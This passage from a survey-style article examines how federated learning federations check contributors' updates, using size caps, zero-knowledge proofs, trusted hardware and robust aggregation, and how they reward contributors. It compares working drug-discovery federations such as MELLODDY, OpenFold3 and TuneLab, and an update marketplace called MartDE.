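The limit applies to each round separately, so a contributor can still do a lot of damage over many rounds. If it pushes the model in the same direction for 100 rounds, it can move the model by up to 10 in total, although honest contributors may pull it back.

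The calculation also assumes equal weights. Federated learning normally weights contributors by their number of records, which they report themselves. A contributor that claims 9,000 records, when the other nine have 1,000 each, gets half the total weight and can move the average by 0.5 per round. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) prevents this by making each contributor prove how many records its committed dataset contains, although invented records still count toward that number.

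Ma and colleagues report an analysis in which capping the length of updates at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all the damage from attackers who enlarge theirs. But by definition, one honest update in ten is longer than the cap, and its sender has to shrink it. Hospitals with unusual patients may be affected most, because a model that fits their patients badly tends to produce large updates.

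The server also has to choose the limit without seeing the updates. *SLVR* (2025) computes the median length under secure multi-party computation and sets the limit at a multiple of that median. If most contributors send long updates, the limit rises too.

### Proving that the update came from training

An update of the right size may have nothing to do with the contributor's data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines proof of training so that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the agreed algorithm produces exactly the submitted model. The contributor could invent that dataset after seeing the current model, so the federation should require contributors to commit to their datasets when they join.

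A committed dataset also allows later audits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model and proves that the model came from the data. An auditor can then request the result of any function of the data, with a proof that the result is correct. A server could use the same approach to verify how many of a hospital's records are duplicates, but not whether the records are true.

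The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof, because it has to cover the arithmetic of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a proving time of 882 seconds per step for Kaizen, a 2024 system, on an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, a hospital that takes 100 steps per round would need about a day to prove one round. Proving that training satisfied differential privacy took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters.

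Some systems are reportedly much faster. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) states that zkDL can prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds. Even at 30 seconds per step, 100 training steps would take 50 minutes to prove.

### Proving a result instead of the process

A contributor can instead prove that its model performs well on certain data. George and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, in which the server rejects an update if its error on the sender's own data is too large. In their test, 100 contributors trained a classifier for handwritten digits over 100 rounds, and in two of those rounds 20 contributors sent a model that labels every image as 0. The final accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% when the server accepted every update.

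This experiment did not use the cryptography. In separate timing tests, a contributor needed 80 seconds to prove the error on four images, and the server needed about one second to check the proof. The server can still see the update in this version, so it could try to reconstruct records from it.

The rule also lets a contributor pass with a perfect score by committing to a dataset in which every image has the label 0 and sending a model that always answers 0. George and colleagues acknowledge that a proof about committed data doesn't show that the data are genuine or representative.

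Test data from someone else would close this loophole, as long as the contributor can't train on them. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), the contributor receives the test set only after committing to its model. This works for only one round, because the contributor can then train on the test set before the next.

Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models: the developer commits to the model, an auditor picks test sequences, and the developer then proves how well the model predicts them. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took, so it stays manageable for much larger models. The owner of a separately trained module could use such a proof to show what the module can do before handing it over, but the proof wouldn't show which data the owner used.

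The next table compares how long each system takes to produce one proof. The systems ran on different hardware, and the zkLLMPoT figures are sums of separately measured operations rather than timings of a complete proof.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armadillo | Size of a masked update | 16,000 parameters | 15 s |
| PoCoFL | Error on four committed images | Small digit classifier | 80 s |
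| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | 328 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Error on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Error on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 s |

### Hardware reports and signed records

Trusted hardware can run the whole training procedure far faster than a contributor can generate a proof of it. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a report that identifies the program it ran, and the server checks the signature. George and colleagues cite Sentinel, which does this for each contributor's training.

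The server then has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to side-channel and physical attacks, which Wang and colleagues warn about in their SecDVA paper. In federated training, the contributor being checked hosts the machine and so has unlimited physical access to it. Even a secure chip will sign a valid report if the contributor trains on fabricated records.

Digital signatures can provide evidence of where records came from. A scanner could sign each image at capture, and the hospital could then prove in zero knowledge that every image in its committed dataset was signed by an approved device. George and colleagues mention that signatures could be added to their framework, but none of their four implementations includes signed records.

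Inventing scans would be harder if scanners signed their images. If the federation accepted each signature only once, it would also catch exact copies held by different contributors. But somebody would have to approve the scanners and keep their keys safe, and a contributor could still use an approved scanner to scan the same patient 50 times. Cropping or resizing an image invalidates its signature, so the hospital would also have to prove that it processed the image correctly. A doctor's signature on a diagnosis would show who made it, but not whether it was correct.

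A signature on the update instead of the data shows only who sent the update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) suggests group signatures, which show that a member of the federation sent an update without revealing which member. A variant can also detect a member who submits twice in one round. The manager who issues the keys must still ensure that nobody joins under two names.

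### Robust averaging under encryption

Robust averaging limits the influence of bad updates and requires no evidence from contributors. If four hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for a parameter, the average is 13.25 but the median is 1.05. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 1.05. Krum compares the distances between whole updates, and FLTrust compares each update with a reference update.

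All of these methods compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The parties could make the comparisons under encryption, but Lesaignoux and colleagues explain why this is slow. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but an encrypted comparison must process every digit, because stopping early would reveal something about the numbers. A median requires many such comparisons for every parameter.

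*PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work between two servers, which run Krum, the trimmed mean or FLTrust on encrypted updates. They decrypt only masked distances or similar intermediate results. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops. Some designs leak more. *EIFFeL* reports that an earlier system, BREA, reveals the distances between updates, which could show which hospitals have similar patients.

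SLVR tests each hidden model on other contributors' validation data under secure multi-party computation. This measures usefulness more directly than distance does, but only for the patients in those contributors' data. Group testing avoids encrypted comparisons by showing the server the sum of the updates in each small group, but this hides each update among fewer others.

Lesaignoux and colleagues give up hiding the updates from the server. The server excludes updates that point in a different direction from the average and proves to everybody else that it followed this rule. They chose a simple rule because proving that the server had correctly computed a median or Krum would take too long. At the scales they tested, producing and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs filled hundreds of megabytes. The proofs would expose a server that secretly dropped a hospital's update, but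 not one that tried to reconstruct the hospital's records.

### False alarms and rare data

Suppose three hospitals have no patients with a rare disease and send 0 for some parameter, while a fourth hospital treats the disease and sends 1. The average is 0.25, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the fourth hospital. Limiting updates to a size of 1 doesn't help the server tell this hospital from an attacker, because an attacker who wanted to send 50 would have to send 1 instead, and the two updates would look the same.

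Outlier detection has no reason to flag duplicated data, because the updates from a copy lie close to those from the original.

Published detection results often combine missed attackers and false alarms in one number. Lesaignoux and colleagues, for example, report the share of contributors that their method classified correctly. With 30 contributors who trained on handwritten characters, it classified all of them correctly under five kinds of attack. Under a sixth, in which attackers keep their updates close to the honest ones, the share was about 91% when 10% of contributors were malicious and 81% when 40% were. A detector that never flagged anyone would reach 90% in the first case, so 91% is only a small improvement.

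The basic version of their method always divides contributors into two groups, so it could exclude up to half of them even when nobody is cheating. They therefore propose an additional test of whether to divide the contributors at all. Averaged over three datasets, the attacks reduced accuracy by 2.7 percentage points with their method, compared with 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. These averages would barely change if the model became useless for a small group of patients.

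The detection scores by Xhemrishi and colleagues also combine both kinds of error. They use the F1 score, which is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{attackers found}}{2\times\text{attackers found}+\text{false alarms}+\text{attackers missed}}$$

On dissimilar CIFAR-10 data with five attackers among 15 contributors, the combined group method scored 0.84, about what a detector would score if it found all five attackers and wrongly flagged two of the ten honest contributors. Cosine similarity scored 0.57, which could mean that it found four attackers and wrongly flagged five honest contributors, or that it found two attackers and flagged nobody else. The federation would lose half of its honest contributors in the first case and none in the second, but Xhemrishi and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately.

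Detection was less reliable when attackers were rare, as they probably are among hospitals. With a single attacker, the group method scored 0.72 on the same data and varied widely between runs. Cosine similarity did worst with many attackers, scoring only 0.38 when there were seven, probably because their contributions pulled the average towards them.

A federation could respond to an unusual update by asking for more evidence instead of excluding the contributor at once. The hospital with the rare disease could prove that it trained as agreed on images signed by its scanners. Because this proof is slow to produce, the hospital would supply it only when the server flagged its update. The proof would show that the hospital had not made up the update, but not that its diagnoses were correct. A doctor whom both sides trust would have to check those against some of the records.

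## How contributors are rewarded, in proposals and in working federations

Quality checks can keep bad contributions out, but a federation that wants to reward good ones also needs a rule for turning scores into rewards. It can divide a fixed budget, pay each owner a price for their dataset, or give contributors with higher scores a better version of the model.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The simplest rule pays each contributor in proportion to its score. If the budget is $P$ and contributor $i$ has the score $s_i$, the payment is

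$$P\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The table shows how hospitals A, B and C would divide $120,000, first with their original data and then if B's data were an exact copy of A's.

| Data | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shapley value | 41,700 | 41,700 | 36,700 |
| Original | Leave-one-out | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| B copies A | Shapley value | 38,000 | 38,000 | 44,000 |
| B copies A | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 120,000 |

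With the original data, switching from the Shapley value to leave-one-out moves about 23,300 dollars to hospital C. If all three hospitals held the same data, every leave-one-out score would be zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

A fixed budget also makes each payment depend on the other contributors' scores. C's Shapley value is 3.67 points whether or not B's data are a copy, but if they are, C's payment rises from 36,700 to 44,000 dollars because the other two scores fall. If the developer instead paid 10,000 dollars per point, C would get 36,700 dollars either way, and the copied data would lower the total bill from 120,000 to 100,000 dollars because the model would be less accurate.

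Scoring contributors is hardly worth the effort when they have similar data. When Ma and colleagues gave nine simulated owners random parts of the same dataset, the owners contributed almost equally, so an equal split would have paid them about the same as payment by score.

### Prices and copies of the model

If each owner names a price, the developer can compare datasets by their score per dollar, and an owner who finds the developer's offer too low can refuse to release the key to its encrypted data. But a dataset's value depends on what the developer has already bought. A developer who values each point at $10,000 would pay up to $60,000 for either A's or B's data, and then only $20,000 for the other's.

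Paying with the model itself requires no money. One possible rule gives the contributor with the highest Shapley value the full model and scales down everyone else's:

$$\text{gain of } i\text{'s copy} = v(I)\,\frac{\phi_i}{\max_j \phi_j}$$

A and B would get the full 12-point model, and C would get one worth 10.6 points, still far more than the 3 it reaches alone. However, C's patients would get less accurate diagnoses and nobody else would benefit, since making another copy of the full model takes almost no resources. The scheme is also awkward to carry out, because the server would have to send C a worse model in every round, and C's updates might then not average well with the others.

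Giving everyone the same model avoids these problems but doesn't reward everyone equally. Hospital C has the lowest Shapley value but benefits most, gaining 9 points over training alone, while A and B gain 6 each.

### Paying less for more privacy

The noise in differential privacy usually makes an update less useful, so contributors that want more protection will tend to earn less under a rule that pays for measured improvement. Some proposals make this tradeoff explicit by letting each contributor choose its own $\varepsilon$ and paying more to those that accept a higher one.

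Suppose two hospitals each report their patients' average blood pressure. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 10 units, and the hospitals limit them to a range of 50 units. The best combined estimate weights each hospital's figure by one over its variance, so let the payments follow these weights. With $n$ patients and Laplace noise, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{10^2}{n}+2\left(\dfrac{50}{n\,\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

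The first term in the denominator comes from chance differences between patients and the second from the noise. At $\varepsilon=1$, a hospital with 100 patients has a weight of 0.67 instead of 1, so it loses a third of its payment. A hospital with 10,000 patients loses half a percent. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, the smaller hospital loses 89% and the larger one loses 7%.

Patients at both hospitals get the same privacy guarantee, but the small hospital gives up a far larger share of its income to provide it. A clinic for HIV or addiction, whose patients may have the most to lose from a leak, would also earn less if it protected them well. Because hospitals receive the money while patients bear the risk, the rule gives hospitals a reason to accept a weaker guarantee on their patients' behalf.

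The argument for such rules is that the developer learns less from noisier data. If noise didn't affect payment, each contributor could demand strong protection and leave the others to make the model accurate. A federation can avoid the dispute by setting one $\varepsilon$ for everybody and using secure aggregation, so that each contributor adds only part of the noise needed to protect the sum.

### Ten drug companies and one shared model

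Several drug-discovery federations have described their arrangements publicly. The table compares three of them. Their published accounts report no scores for individual contributors.

| Federation | Contributors | Protection of the updates | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Secure aggregation | The same shared layers for everyone |
| Federated OpenFold3 | Five drug companies | Aggregation described as privacy-preserving | The shared model, which the members own |
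| TuneLab | Eli Lilly and selected biotech companies | Encrypted transfer to a third party, which combines the updated models | Access to Lilly's models |

MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* lists its members as Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Servier, Janssen, Merck and Novartis. They trained models to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, using more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, according to the project's paper, *MELLODDY* (2022).

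*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which ten companies trained a model's earlier layers together, while each kept its own final layer to make predictions for its confidential tests. The project's risk analysis found that someone who saw one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's training data. Differential privacy reduced accuracy too much, so the companies relied on secure aggregation, with an extra mask that hid even the sum of the updates from the server. A member could still discover that some company had used a compound, but not which company.

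Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect model in classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% in estimating the strength of their activity. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the improvements modest. It puts the companies' own classification models at 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a model at 0.7 would rise to about 0.712. The gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%.

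Oldenhof and colleagues discuss contribution scoring only as a problem. They suggest that the companies could calculate their own scores, as Pejó and colleagues had proposed, if some form of verifiable computation prevented false reports. By design, the server never saw the combined model, so it couldn't test it. Because the final layers were private, the same change to the shared layers could also help one company and hurt another, so a single utility function would have had to weigh ten companies' interests against one another.

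Computing costs alone would not have ruled out leave-one-out scores. In its third year, the project spent 1.189 million dollars on computing for 219 runs, or about 5,400 dollars per run. Ten more runs, each leaving out one company, would have cost about 54,000 dollars at that average. The privacy risk would have been more serious. If a compound seemed to be in the training data only when a certain company took part, the others could conclude that the company had worked on it. Oldenhof and colleagues describe this attack for companies that join or leave during training, and suggest a legal rule allowing them to do so only in groups.

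Every member received the same shared layers, and at least one participant thought the result unfair. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan recalled that "if you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," while companies that contributed little gained more. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the hospital example. The project's scientific paper also found diminishing returns from additional data, so a company that already has a lot of data has less to gain from everyone else's.

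Oldenhof and colleagues think scores matter most when a federation sells its model and has to divide the proceeds. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the MELLODDY partners instead planned to offer the technology to other drug companies for a fee.

### Five companies and OpenFold3

OpenFold3 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them. In October 2025, the software company Apheris announced that five drug companies would train it further on their private data, as reported in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. The companies were AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda.

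The companies trained a shared model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of high-quality predictions of the contact between protein and molecule rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of correctly placed molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, according to Apheris' *OpenFold Expands AI for Biological Modeling Mission with Two New Members* (2025). Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the shared model beat the best public model by 11 and 10 points respectively, and that it also beat every model trained on one company's data alone. The margin over those single-company models matters most to a company deciding whether to join, but Apheris' summary doesn't give it.

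Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains how the five companies kept their contributions comparable. They agreed on quality thresholds and a common format, and each checked its own data locally. Each supplied 16 high-end graphics processors for about a month. No company could start the next round until all five had sent their updates, which Apheris says ensured that they contributed equally. This rule makes each company take part in the same number of rounds but doesn't measure what its data added.

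Apheris says it also tests finished models for leaks by attacking them. It doesn't name the method that protects the updates, so it is unclear whether anyone could calculate scores from those updates.

In a follow-up project, AISB Bind, four companies will contribute structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind, and results from large-scale screening. Counting records would be even less useful there, because a structure and a screening result aren't comparable units.

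### Model access for 1,000 measurements

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 with models trained on data that cost it more than a billion dollars, as Buntz (2025) reports in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*. Selected biotech companies use the models for free and help train them in return. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* notes that this improves Lilly's own models.

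Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) sets out the terms for companies that join through Revvity's software. Each must provide at least 1,000 experimental results a year, for example five measurements on each of 200 molecules. A company that provides 1,000 results gets the same basic access as one that provides 50,000. Results on near-identical molecules count as much toward the requirement as results that add new information.

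Lilly does its quality control before training. It compares each applicant's laboratory protocols with its own to decide whether the data are compatible. It also interviews applicants about the rigour of their science, according to Amsen, and had accepted only about 50 of more than 600. This is somewhat like a buyer relying on a hospital's tier, since Lilly judges the laboratory instead of the records.

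A third party combines the updated models and monitors their performance. If it receives each company's model separately, as Revvity's document implies, it could score the companies, but the document doesn't mention scoring. Revvity says that sending back only updated models makes it impossible for other organisations to know about the training data. This claim is too strong, because MELLODDY's members could test a combined update for individual compounds. Neither Revvity's document nor the press reports give a figure for how much the partners' data have improved Lilly's models.

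Pejó and colleagues mention phone keyboards as an example of federated learning among millions of devices. A keyboard model trained this way can give better suggestions to everyone who installs it, including people whose phones never took part, so the reward doesn't depend on a contributor's individual score.

### A marketplace for updates

In a federated data marketplace, a buyer pays for model updates instead of data. Qian, Wang and colleagues, in *MartDE*, propose a 2026 design that hides the sellers' scores from the buyer until it has chosen whom to buy from:

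1. The buyer trains briefly on a small dataset of its own to get a reference update.
2. Each seller encrypts its update with its own key. The buyer calculates the cosine similarity between the encrypted update and the reference, and returns the result, which only the seller can decrypt.
3. Each seller divides its score by its asking price and splits the result into shares for the buyer and a second server. These two find the sellers with the highest ratios. They must not collude.
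4. The chosen sellers reveal their scores and prices to the buyer, which checks them against earlier commitments and signatures.

A seller with a score of 0.6 and a price of $2 has a score-to-price ratio of 0.3, so it would lose to a seller with a score of 0.5 and a price of $1. The buyer chooses fewer sellers as the model becomes more accurate.

Qian and colleagues tested the design on standard image datasets with 100 simulated sellers. Ten sellers took part in each round, and two of them were attackers. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 71.7% accuracy and the buyer saved 74% of the cost of buying every update. The closest competitor, DDFed, reached 70.2% and saved 39%.

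The savings may not carry over to a real market, because the sellers' prices were random numbers between 1 and 2, unrelated to the quality of their data. The buyer could therefore find good data at low prices. Real sellers with good data would probably charge more.

Like other scores based on cosine similarity, this one can reward duplicates and penalise unusual data. As published, the fourth step compares the seller's reported score with other numbers the seller supplied, not with the encrypted score the buyer calculated. A seller could therefore report 0.9 instead of 0.3 throughout, and the buyer could detect this only by recalculating the score after receiving the update.

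MartDE leaves payment to other systems, and Qian and colleagues report no sales to real buyers. TuneLab comes closer to an actual trade, but it requires a fixed number of measurements in exchange, regardless of how much they improve the model.
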